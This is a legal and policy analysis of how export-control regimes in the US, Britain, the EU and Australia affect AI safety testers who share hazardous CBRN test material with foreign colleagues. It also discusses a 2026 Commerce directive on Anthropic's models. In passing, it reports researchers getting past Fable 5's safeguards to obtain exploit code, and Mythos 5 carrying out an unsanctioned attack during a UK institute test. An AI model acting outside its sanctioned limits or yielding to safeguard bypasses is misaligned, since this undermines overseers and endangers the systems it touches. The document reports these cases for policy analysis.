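Some information about radioactive sources is legally protected. Quist describes Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but restricted. It covers detailed security measures for nuclear and certain radioactive materials, if disclosing those measures could make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. A test that used a real hospital's security plan could fall within this category. A model's general advice on getting past a guard probably wouldn't, because the category protects the security measures of particular licence holders.

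Criminal law fills part of the gap. Federal law forbids people to make or possess a radiological weapon. It also forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, which includes radiological weapons, if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. An evaluator who shares test results with a colleague has no such intent or knowledge, so the offence shouldn't apply to her.

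No export rule is aimed at know-how for dispersing radioactive material. BIS would still control an answer that contained technology for listed equipment, and the ITAR might cover equipment designed for military use. But an unclassified answer about a crude device would usually need no licence.

The wording of the Atomic Energy Act leaves some doubt about whether the design of a radiological weapon is Restricted Data. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and has a weapon as its principal purpose, and it defines atomic energy to include energy from "nuclear transformation". Radioactive decay is a nuclear transformation, so on a literal reading a radiological weapon might be an atomic weapon and its design might be Restricted Data. The Energy Department's presumptions don't support this reading, since the weapon designs they list are for nuclear explosives. But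 one of the department's criteria for classification mentions the use of special nuclear material in a terrorist attack, so the status of a device that dispersed plutonium would be less clear than that of one built around an industrial radioactive source.

Someone worried about the spread of dangerous knowledge might want to close the gap, but it is mostly convenient for AI testers, who can often work with foreign colleagues on radiological questions without permission. Their main legal problem is classified threat information from the government, which an export exemption couldn't release.

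The table shows who could authorise a laboratory to share different kinds of test material with a foreign colleague. It covers colleagues without a green card or refugee status and, except in the first row, material to which no exclusion for public information applies.

| Test material | Main rules | Who could authorise sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic physics and published, unclassified reactor information | Usually none | No authorisation needed |
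| Unpublished know-how about civilian reactors | Part 810 | Energy Department, in advance for 51 destinations and case by case for others |
| Unclassified know-how about enrichment or reprocessing | Part 810 | Energy Department, case by case for every country |
| Know-how about dual-use equipment | EAR | BIS, where a licence is needed |
| Simulations of nuclear explosions and their effects | ITAR Category XVI | DDTC, unless the Atomic Energy Act puts the information under another agency |
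| Nuclear weapon designs and other Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | The US government, under an agreement such as the one with Britain; no export licence is enough |
| Detailed security measures at licensed nuclear or radioactive sites | Safeguards Information rules | NRC |
| Unclassified know-how for dispersing radioactive material | No dedicated export rule | Usually no authorisation needed |
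| Classified information about radiological threats | Classification rules | The agency that classified it |

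## Do export controls hinder testing in practice?

Export controls probably slow some tests and keep foreign experts out of others, but the public evidence for this is more legal reasoning than recorded cases. The people who complain of delay want the rules changed, and they don't name a test that was stopped. Export controls did cut foreigners off from two advanced models for 18 days in June 2026, but the government was worried about hacking then, not weapons of mass destruction.

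### A month against a few weeks

The main estimate in the debate comes from Bloomfield and colleagues, who say that a first licence from BIS or DDTC can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their evaluations in weeks. One round of tests may need several authorisations, because the two agencies apply different criteria and several foreigners may take part. In their view, a laboratory can delay its release while competitors go ahead, accept a worse test by using only Americans, or share the material without a licence and risk civil and criminal penalties. They fear that some companies will test less.

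The estimate is plausible, though the article doesn't say how many applications it is based on. How much the delay matters also depends on when the laboratory applies. A developer usually knows well before a release which foreign specialists it will want. According to the same article, both agencies can also issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A laboratory that got one in January could use it for every model it tested that year. The delay would then mainly affect the first application, new staff and outside evaluators the laboratory hadn't used before. Anthropic also tests snapshots of a model during training, so not all of its testing has to fit into the last few weeks before a release.

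Planning ahead has limits, however, because a multiyear authorisation covers specified information, and nobody knows exactly what a model will produce until someone prompts it. An aircraft manufacturer can list the drawings it wants to send abroad, but an AI laboratory would need permission broad enough to cover unexpected answers, and those are the ones an agency would be most reluctant to approve in advance.

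In OpenAI's letter, Lehane complains of "a lengthy license approval process" without giving its length, the number of applications or an example. The letter is marked as containing no confidential business information, though, so he was unlikely to name a delayed test. He also asks, as an alternative, for confirmation that no authorisation is needed, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't sure it needed a licence.

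The two documents are also not fully independent, because Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenAI's letter as a sign that the obstacles they describe "appear to pose genuine operational challenges". The letter shows that a major developer thought the problem worth raising with the White House, but not how large the problem is.

Better evidence would include how many licences developers have sought for evaluations, how long each took, and how often laboratories took foreign specialists off projects or dropped questions from tests. Neither document includes any of this or cites an enforcement case against a tester. But the lack of examples proves little, because a test that a company's lawyers stopped would not appear in a system card, and a laboratory that invites only Americans has no reason to announce it. Few companies would volunteer that they had shared controlled information without permission.

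Some international work does get done. To show why foreign experts matter, Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in DNA screening and helped to patch them. The researchers worked at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. All three countries belong to the Australia Group, so most controlled biological know-how can pass between them without an EAR licence. The example supports their point, but it also suggests that the rules often allow foreign experts to take part.

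Anthropic cuts material from its public risk reports, partly because of export rules. This is a documented effect on the reporting of tests, but it doesn't show that anyone was unable to run one.

The estimate of a month or more is also about biology and covers only BIS and DDTC. It should apply reasonably well to chemical tests, which can also need DDTC's authorisation. It is less relevant to radiological tests, which often need no licence, and to nuclear ones. An Energy Department authorisation for enrichment know-how involves several other agencies and could easily take longer than a month, but neither document discusses it.

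### Answers that need a licence

Licensing delays matter only if models produce information that needs a licence. The best public evidence that they do is the Law Reform Institute's trial, in which models from all four developers produced what was probably ITAR technical data. Safety testers use helpful-only models and try much harder to elicit such information than the institute did, so they will probably see more of it.

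But the threshold was low, since a model had to produce such data in only one category of the munitions list, and a single answer could be enough. The classifications were one specialist's judgement and don't bind DDTC. Most of the munitions list concerns conventional arms, so the undisclosed categories may be unrelated to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Above all, the trial didn't measure whether anyone had trouble getting permission to share what the models produced.

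The same finding also gives companies a reason to test. Just Security argues that if a public chatbot gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer is probably the exporter, because it decides who may use the model and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable without intending to break the rules. Even if a user jailbroke the model, the developer wouldn't automatically escape liability. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the risk of liability should make companies evaluate their models more carefully before release.

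An AI company may worry that showing one hazardous answer to a Canadian virologist during a test would breach export controls. But if it skips the test and releases the model, the model may give the same answer to thousands of users, some of them in countries where no licence would be available. A company that takes its liability seriously should therefore worry more about the release than the test. Skipping tests also leaves a risk inside the company because, as Just Security points out, foreign employees use internal models in their ordinary work, often before safeguards are added, and could come across controlled information that way.

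The incentive to test has weaknesses. Just Security's view of who counts as the exporter is an inference from the rules, and a company may not fear a liability that no agency has asserted. Criminal penalties for export violations also generally depend on wilfulness, so a report showing that a model readily gives out controlled information could become evidence against a company that released the model anyway. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a narrower test. But civil liability is strict, so not knowing protects a company much less there, and California's SB 53 and developers' own policies give them other reasons to test.

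Liability for a model's answers can therefore push a company to test, but it doesn't help the company include foreigners. The quickest way to satisfy both concerns is to have only Americans test the model thoroughly, which Bloomfield and colleagues say sacrifices quality.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees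 in the United States.

According to another law firm, HSF Kramer, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the directive after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration.

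Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report with another explanation, that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. Neither explanation involves chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The table shows how the directive changed the position of foreign testers.

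| Date in 2026 | What happened | Position of a foreign tester |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for both models | No access to either without a licence; Anthropic turns both off for all customers |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts some people from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff, and foreign staff of certain trusted partners, may use Mythos 5 |
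| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | No licence needed under the directive |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Access to Fable 5 restored; Mythos 5 still limited to approved organisations |

The second letter didn't mention exemptions for Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could apparently use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which had more.

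### Was it an export at all?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that certain exports now need a licence. The letter cited two legal grounds: a power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an EAR rule about items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

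Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second ground covers a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. The essay's main objection is that using a model may not count as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and receives a reply, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it.

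Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Commerce seems to have assumed that it already had this power.

The government could reply that giving users access to a model might amount to releasing the technology if they can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. This means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this reply unconvincing because the EAR already deal with a similar case. Showing a foreign person in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from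 it to the source code.

Hoefer is more concerned with how the government made the decision. Commerce set policy through a private letter, without the public consultation that usually precedes a rule. CAISI already tests advanced models, but the government has published no standard for which findings will lead to which restrictions. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. Hoefer also presents the argument for acting quickly, which is that the government can't take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late.

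No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded Commerce's legal powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers, confirms that Legion dropped the case after access returned.

### Did testers lose access?

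The directive's terms barred foreign testers along with all other foreign users. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. From 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's British staff continue.

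But in its two statements, Anthropic doesn't name a safety tester who had to stop work, and neither do Mayer Brown or HSF Kramer in their analyses. The directive arrived three days after the release, too late to interrupt Anthropic's pre-release tests. It could have interrupted later red-teaming or foreign employees' work on safeguards. Anthropic confirms that the directive covered those employees but doesn't describe how it affected their projects.

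Americans continued testing. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. By 30 June they had agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic built the new safeguards in response to the directive, so CAISI must have tested them while the controls were in force. For about two weeks the government in effect imposed the American-only option that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, but it did so to restrict access to a model, not because of anything in a test report.

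A post of 23 October from AISI, the British institute, examines why Mythos 5 carried out an unsanctioned attack during one of the institute's own tests. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released the next model on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. It was reportedly the first time the institute had not received a major model before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access.

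The available evidence doesn't show that export controls blocked this test. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and Commerce had lifted the June controls two months earlier. Around the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. If the June directive made Anthropic wary of sharing models abroad, export controls could be reducing foreign testing even when no licence is required, but nothing published shows that the directive had this effect.

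The loss could still matter for safety. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American testers can't simply take over its work.

### From hacking to weapons tests

The June directive restricted access to a model, whereas the difficulty with CBRN tests is the information in a model's answers. *Harvard Law Review* discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that Commerce could connect the two by treating individual answers as controlled "technology", the same theory that underlies the concern about biological tests. Commerce didn't rely on this theory in June. Its letter was about the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make. Laboratories therefore learned nothing new from the episode about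 whether they need a licence to show a transcript to a foreign colleague.

Commerce's directive relied on the theory that access to a model is itself an export, which would affect more tests if it applied generally. Today, whether a laboratory needs a licence depends on what the model's answers contain. Under Commerce's theory, BIS could require a licence before a foreign specialist used the model at all, even for one of the harmless design tasks that Anthropic uses as early indicators. A radiological expert whose transcripts needed no licence could still need one to use the model. Commerce withdrew the directive before a court could rule on this theory.

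The case does show that the government can act in less than a month. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from part of the directive after 14 days and ended the whole directive after 18. But Anthropic was negotiating with senior officials over a model that had just become unavailable. A small evaluation company applying to share a scoring guide with a Swiss virologist is unlikely to get the same attention.

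Another possible deterrent is unrelated to nationality. Outside researchers found a weakness, the government heard about it, and within days Anthropic had to withdraw the model. A developer could reasonably worry that a frank report on a weapons risk would have the same result. Without a published standard of the kind Hoefer wants, the developer can't tell in advance which findings are safe to report. An exemption for sharing test material with foreign colleagues wouldn't remove that worry.

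Anthropic, however, responded publicly by promising the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and technical staff to work alongside official evaluators. It isn't clear how freely a company makes such promises just after an order like this one. HSF Kramer raises a similar doubt about the voluntary review of new models that the White House announced on 2 June, because developers that don't take part now know what Commerce may do. Still, the threat of controls may well increase testing by the US government, if it has any general effect, though foreign testers get no such benefit.

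### What the agencies have said since 2025

As of December 2026, more than a year after OpenAI's request, BIS and DDTC don't appear to have issued any guidance on AI safety testing. Just Security had complained that neither agency had given authoritative guidance on model outputs of any kind.

BIS's publications cover only related subjects. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes BIS guidance from May 2025 that warned companies about using American technology to train and run Chinese AI models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that BIS may blacklist a foreign company that trains models for Chinese parties if those models could support weapons of mass destruction. The guidance targets people who train models for Chinese clients, not people who check whether a model is dangerous.

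On 31 May 2026, BIS issued further guidance to make clear that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips went to a third country, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*.

BIS then issued a rule on remote access to computing power, effective 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including the control on model weights and the related provision on weights produced abroad that remained in the August text of the EAR. Lifting these controls makes little difference to most foreign evaluators, who can work without the weights.

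A laboratory can still consult BIS's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions*, but its document on License Exception GOV, the exception for governments, dates from 2014, long before anyone was testing chatbots for weapons risks. The three opinions on cloud software suggest that BIS can settle a question like this without writing a new rule. Companies relied on them for years, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, when Commerce sent Anthropic a letter that seemed to contradict them.

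## How do other countries' export laws treat this kind of testing?

An American exemption could let a laboratory in San Francisco send an AI model's hazardous answer to London, but it couldn't let a tester in London send one back, because British law controls that transfer. Britain, the European Union and Australia each regulate biological, chemical and nuclear dual-use items together, although they list them separately and mostly leave out radiological weapons. Their rules differ when a tester shows information to a foreign colleague in the same office. British law almost never treats this as an export, while Australia now requires a permit unless an exemption applies.

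### Britain: where the reader is

British controls on technology depend on where the recipient is. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* explains that sharing inside the country generally needs no licence, whatever the recipient's nationality. If the Canadian virologist from the earlier example worked in London, a colleague could show her a model's answer about ricin without a licence. Opening the same answer on a trip to Toronto would require a licence, even if she were British.

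The guidance covers most ways testers share material, including email, shared screens and recorded presentations. It also covers phone calls in which someone reads out the relevant part of a document or describes it closely enough to have the same effect. Encrypting a file doesn't remove the need for a licence if someone abroad is meant to read it.

The UK government requires a licence to send controlled technology to reviewers overseas, because intending to publish it doesn't put it in the public domain. The EAR, by contrast, treats a manuscript as published while it is out for review.

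The guidance dates from 2021 and doesn't mention AI models, but two of its examples are relevant. The first is penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a computer system. If testers abroad are likely to see and review controlled technology, the company needs a licence before the test begins. By analogy, a British AI company that hired red-teamers abroad might need a licence before anyone had seen the model's answers.

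In the second example, a company lets people overseas use controlled design software through its intranet. They can use the software without a licence, but may need one to download the results if they contain controlled technology. If officials treated a chatbot the same way, they would control its answers but not access to the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead controlled access to Anthropic's models rather than their answers.

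Britain's dual-use regulation, which it inherited from the EU, puts all the domains in one annex, and a separate order covers military items. The Export Control Joint Unit handles licences for both, so a British tester doesn't have to deal with separate agencies as an American one does. For most items, the annex controls technology only if it is peculiarly responsible for what makes the item sensitive, but for nuclear items it controls all directly associated technology. A nuclear answer is therefore more likely to need a licence than an equally vague biological one.

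### Does a safety test have a "WMD purpose"?

The UK government's *Export Control Order 2008* (2008) bars people from passing on technology within the country if they know that someone intends it for "WMD purposes" and that it may be used abroad. The same applies if the government has warned them of this.

The definition, which the University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls* quotes, covers use in connection with developing, producing or spreading chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also covers detecting and identifying them, which is a problem for safety testers because, read literally, it could include work meant to prevent an attack. The UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* exempts items for British emergency services, which suggests the government thinks protective work could otherwise fall within the rule.

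An AI test looks for a capability in a model and doesn't detect a weapon, so it probably falls outside the definition. But the guidance doesn't say so, and it describes the scope as "any activity potentially connected to any aspect of a WMD programme". The maximum prison sentence is ten years. British testers therefore have a milder version of the worry Americans have about the US-person rule, and the British government could resolve it by adding a paragraph to the guidance.

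The same controls cover technical assistance, such as help developing or testing something for a WMD purpose, even if no technology changes hands. If the controls applied to a safety test, the tester would have to apply to the Export Control Joint Unit case by case, because the UK government doesn't allow exporters to use its open general licences for WMD purposes.

The definition doesn't include radiological weapons. The government controls exports of radioactive sources as a separate category, which fits the American pattern of regulating the material more closely than the know-how.

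### The European Union: one list, many licensing offices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) controls electronic transfers of dual-use technology to places outside the EU's customs territory. Its single list covers all the domains and draws on separate international agreements, including the Australia Group's for chemical and biological items. Member states control military items themselves under common rules.

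National authorities decide on most licences, so a Dutch evaluator and a German one apply to different offices under the same regulation. Most dual-use items can move freely between member states, but sensitive items on a shorter list still need authorisation. An evaluator in Paris could often send a report to Berlin without a licence, but might need one to send it to London. The regulation also applies directly in Northern Ireland, according to the UK government's *NTE 2021/12* (2021), so a tester in Belfast must follow different rules from a colleague in London.

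The EU has no general deemed export rule, but its rules on technical assistance can apply to a conversation within its borders. *The new EU dual use regulation enters into force*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explains that technical assistance includes help for a resident of another country who is temporarily in the EU. An expert in Paris who explained a model's answer to a visiting American evaluator could be giving such help. If the evaluator lived in Paris, this part of the rule wouldn't apply.

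Even with a visitor, the expert would need authorisation only in certain cases, such as when the national authority has told the expert that the listed items concerned may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that carry them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. That should rarely happen in a well-run test. The catch-all for unlisted items covers the same uses, and neither rule names radiological weapons.

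The regulation's introduction also calls for a special authorisation for large projects. This authorisation was meant for industry, but a developer planning to test several models with the same foreign partners could try to use it.

### Australia's version of the deemed export rule

Australia has moved closer to the American approach. Until recently, Australians needed a permit to send controlled technology abroad but not to share it with foreigners within Australia. The Parliament of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* (2024) made it an offence to supply such technology to a foreign person inside the country without a permit. The maximum penalty includes ten years in prison. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024), enforcement began in March 2025, after a grace period.

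Australia's rule covers everything in the military and dual-use parts of its Defence and Strategic Goods List. A company that gives technology to its own foreign employee is supplying it to another person, so a laboratory in Sydney would have to check its staff much as one in San Francisco does.

Australian law exempts many foreigners, however. Permanent residents count as Australians, and citizens of approved countries can receive most controlled technology inside Australia without a permit. So can people with certain security clearances from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand or the United States. The law also excludes fundamental research, but only if researchers intend to disclose the results or would ordinarily publish them, so confidential test results would rarely qualify.

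The same Act removed permit requirements for most transfers between Australia, Britain and the United States. Australians still have to notify the Defence Department before such a transfer, according to the University of Queensland's *Important changes to export controls*. Giving notice should be manageable for a finished, checked report, but it is harder during a live test because nobody knows what the model will write next.

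The Australian Government's *Defence Trade Controls (Excluded DSGL goods and DSGL technology) Determination 2024* (2024) lists sensitive items that the exemptions don't cover. The list includes the main chemical warfare agents, biological agents modified to cause more casualties, and software that simulates the effects of nuclear explosions. It also covers ricin and saxitoxin, and the know-how to produce them. Most natural pathogens aren't on the list, so an Australian could discuss growing an unlisted one with an American colleague without a permit, but would need a permit to discuss producing ricin. The EAR treats an Australian working in California similarly.

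The list's entry on biological agents also includes radioactive materials selected or modified to cause casualties. Related technology is excluded too, so an Australian laboratory could need a permit to share an answer about a radiological weapon, while an American laboratory could share the same answer freely.

The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) attributes the chemical and biological exclusions to all three countries' membership of the Australia Group, and the nuclear ones to the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the statement, American law required some of the exclusions. But Australia Group membership alone doesn't explain where the Australian government drew the line, because most members, including the United States, already let most biological know-how pass between them more easily than nerve agents.

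| Question | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one instrument cover all the domains? | One regulation for dual-use items; member states control military ones | One regulation for dual-use items and one order for military items and WMD purposes | One list for military and dual-use items |
| Does each domain have separate entries? | Yes | Yes, with a broader technology rule for nuclear items | Yes |
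| Do the rules name radiological weapons? | Not in the catch-all | Not in the definition of WMD purposes | Yes, as modified radioactive materials in the military part |
| Does sharing with a foreign colleague at home need permission? | Generally no, but help for a temporary visitor sometimes does | No, unless it is for a WMD purpose abroad | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

### One report, from London to San Francisco and back

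Suppose the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests an American developer's unreleased model for biological and chemical risks. The model runs on a server in California, and the testers work in London.

1. A tester types a prompt that contains controlled know-how. British law ignores the server's location and looks at who will read the prompt. If nobody at the developer will see it, AISI probably hasn't exported anything. If American staff will review the logs, it may need a British licence.
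2. The model's answer arrives in London. This is an American export, so the developer has to check US rules. It would usually need no EAR licence for an answer about a natural pathogen, but it would need one for ricin, and DDTC's authorisation for a nerve agent. Britain requires no export licence for information coming in.
3. The testers discuss the answer in their office. British law lets them do so whatever their nationality, but American controls can follow the information abroad. If one of the testers is an Indian citizen, showing her the answer could count as a re-export to India.
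4. AISI emails its report to the developer. If the report contains controlled technology, this is a British export to the United States. A general licence may cover it, but national general licences leave out the most sensitive items. Otherwise AISI would have to apply for a licence, which typically lasts two years for a single recipient, or five if it is an open individual licence.
5. An American engineer reads the report in San Francisco. She needs no permission to read it, but if she shows it to a Canadian colleague she is making a deemed export, even though the report came from Britain.
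6. The developer replies with new safeguards and more examples of harmful answers. This is another American export, with the same checks as the first.

A broad enough American exemption could cover the second, third, fifth and sixth steps. AISI would still need to check its prompts and report against British law. An American who downloaded the report in London and carried it home on a laptop could also need a British licence, so meeting in person wouldn't avoid the problem.

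### When governments share with each other

Government institutes have some legal routes that private testers don't. In Britain, most export controls on military items don't bind the Crown. If the government owns the military technology, or has similar rights over it, the department concerned can issue a letter that allows a transfer without a licence. AISI is part of the government, so it might be able to send a report on a nerve agent this way. But the UK government describes this immunity only for military technology, so AISI might need a licence for a report on a natural pathogen, even though the United States controls that subject less tightly than nerve agents. It is also unclear whether the Crown would own a report consisting mostly of answers from a company's model.

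Australian law is more flexible. It lets people supply most controlled technology without a permit under an arrangement between Australia and another country, which can be as simple as an understanding between an Australian minister and a foreign authority. Australian public servants can also share most controlled technology within Australia as part of their duties. Neither exemption covers items on the exclusion list, so an Australian institute could use them for many biological tests but not for the most dangerous chemical ones.

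AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have both tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The public accounts don't show whether the two institutes exchanged any hazardous answers or, if they did, what legal permission they used. They could have avoided most licensing questions by sharing only scores and general conclusions. Those would help the other government judge how serious the risk is, but a developer usually needs the harmful answers themselves to fix its safeguards.

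Classified findings are further restricted because the country that supplied them normally controls what happens to them. The European Union, for example, requires the originator's written consent before anyone downgrades or declassifies such information. An institute that learned about a weakness from another government's classified test might therefore be unable to warn the developer. It also could not pass on nuclear weapon designs received under the 1958 agreement between Britain and the United States.

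### What the supplier groups have agreed

The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group could make joint tests easier by agreeing on how their lists apply to test material. Neither appears to have published a position on this in 2025 or 2026, but both meet in private, so their members may have discussed it.

A paper by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a similar gap for AI models and the data used to train them. It finds that many governments are unsure how the international standards apply and that they interpret key terms differently, and it recommends that they publish their interpretations. It also suggests new entries for sensitive AI technologies such as facial recognition, in EU law or in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a third group that deals mainly with conventional arms. The paper doesn't discuss transcripts of safety tests, but it examines nearly the same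 definition of technology that British and Australian officials would apply to such transcripts.

Because the definition is shared, a common interpretation would help testers in many countries at once. But the Australia Group could offer an interpretation only for chemical and biological tests, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group only for nuclear ones. Radiological weapons aren't the main subject of either group. Each government would also have to put the interpretation into effect under its own law, and British and Australian law would still differ on whether a conversation in one office needs a permit.

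## What would an exemption for testing contain, and who could grant it?

BIS and DDTC could exempt most biological and chemical tests under their existing powers, without waiting for Congress or foreign governments. They would have to choose a legal instrument and then settle the harder question of what counts as a genuine test. OpenAI and Bloomfield et al. propose different instruments, and neither proposal defines a test.

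### The two proposals

In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI on the last day for comments.

| | Lehane, for OpenAI | Bloomfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | General authorisations, or confirmation that companies don't need them | Guidance, then an EAR licence exception and a parallel ITAR exemption |
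| Domains | All four CBRN domains "and other sensitive domains" | Biology, with the other three addressed at the same time |
| Activities | Testing and other safety work | Tests, and the safeguards that developers build in response |
| Who may share | US companies | Approved organisations |
| Who may receive | "Vetted personnel" | Screened specialists from specified low-risk countries |
| Other conditions | None stated | Biosecurity protocols, records kept for government review, periodic audits |

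Lehane doesn't say who would vet the personnel or by what standard. In his next, more specific request, he asks the Justice Department to give companies immunity when they test their models for child safety risks, provided they work under strict containment and follow protocols cleared by a specialist office or a similarly reputable body. The same arrangement would suit weapons tests. A company could write a protocol, have specialists clear it, and then follow it without asking permission for each disclosure.

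The phrase "other sensitive domains" would be hard to write into a rule, because export agencies grant permissions for particular entries on their lists and the phrase could cover anything from hacking tools to missile guidance. Bloomfield and colleagues are more precise, but they offer their conditions as examples. They don't name the low-risk countries or say who would approve and audit the organisations.

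### Guidance and licences for named people

Guidance can be the quickest option, because an agency can explain its own rules without consulting the public first. BIS could issue it for dual-use items in every domain and DDTC for military ones, while the Energy Department would have to explain its own nuclear rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want guidance that endorses genuine biosecurity tests, explains which licences suit them and confirms that they don't breach the US-person rule. They also want guaranteed response times for applications, which would depend more on staffing than on legal interpretation.

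An agency can't use guidance to waive a licence requirement that clearly applies, such as the one for sharing confidential know-how about ricin with a Canadian.

The relief may also be temporary. According to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*, BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that let "bona fide" (genuine) data centre operators keep using their advanced chips until further notice if they otherwise complied with the EAR. BIS gave no date for that notice. A laboratory with a similar assurance could continue testing but couldn't plan far ahead.

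Licences for named people are already available and give firmer protection. BIS, DDTC and the Energy Department each license the information they control, so a laboratory that tests all four domains might need licences from all three. A licence takes a month or more to get, which matters less if it then lasts for years, but it won't cover new staff or unexpected answers.

### What is a general authorisation?

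The Energy Department uses this term for the advance permissions in its nuclear export rules, but BIS and DDTC have no standard instrument by that name. OpenAI's request could therefore mean anything from a letter to a new regulation. In 2022 DDTC began piloting something similar, "open general licences" for moving military items already exported from the United States among Australia, Britain and Canada.

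In his second letter to Anthropic, on 26 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and those of Anthropic (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A similar letter could exempt testers. Listing organisations instead of individuals would suit testing because a listed evaluator wouldn't have to apply again when it hired someone new.

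Commerce wrote that letter within two weeks of imposing the restriction, but it was relaxing a requirement it had also created by letter. The licence requirements for pathogens and precursors are in published regulations, so BIS would probably have to issue a licence or amend the rules. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing that the original restriction had gone through no interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). But Defense, State and Energy normally help review licence applications, so they would expect to be consulted on an exemption and might object if Commerce gave standing permission to share weapons-related know-how without them.

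Secrecy is another problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government doesn't publish the letters it uses to impose licence requirements. If Commerce granted permissions in unpublished letters too, a large developer could negotiate one while a small evaluation company might never learn that the permission existed.

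### Changing the regulations or the law

BIS can write a licence exception for the items it controls in any domain, and it can put a rule into effect before the public has commented. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a recent example, a rule on remote access to chips that BIS issued on 15 November 2026. The rule was to take effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards, and it was in force four days after BIS issued it.

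Getting the departments to agree on a text can take much longer. BIS's announcement described the chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. An exemption for testing would need at least as much agreement, since DDTC would have to write the ITAR part, which would matter most for nerve agents and pathogens modified as weapons. Neither BIS nor DDTC could release Restricted Data.

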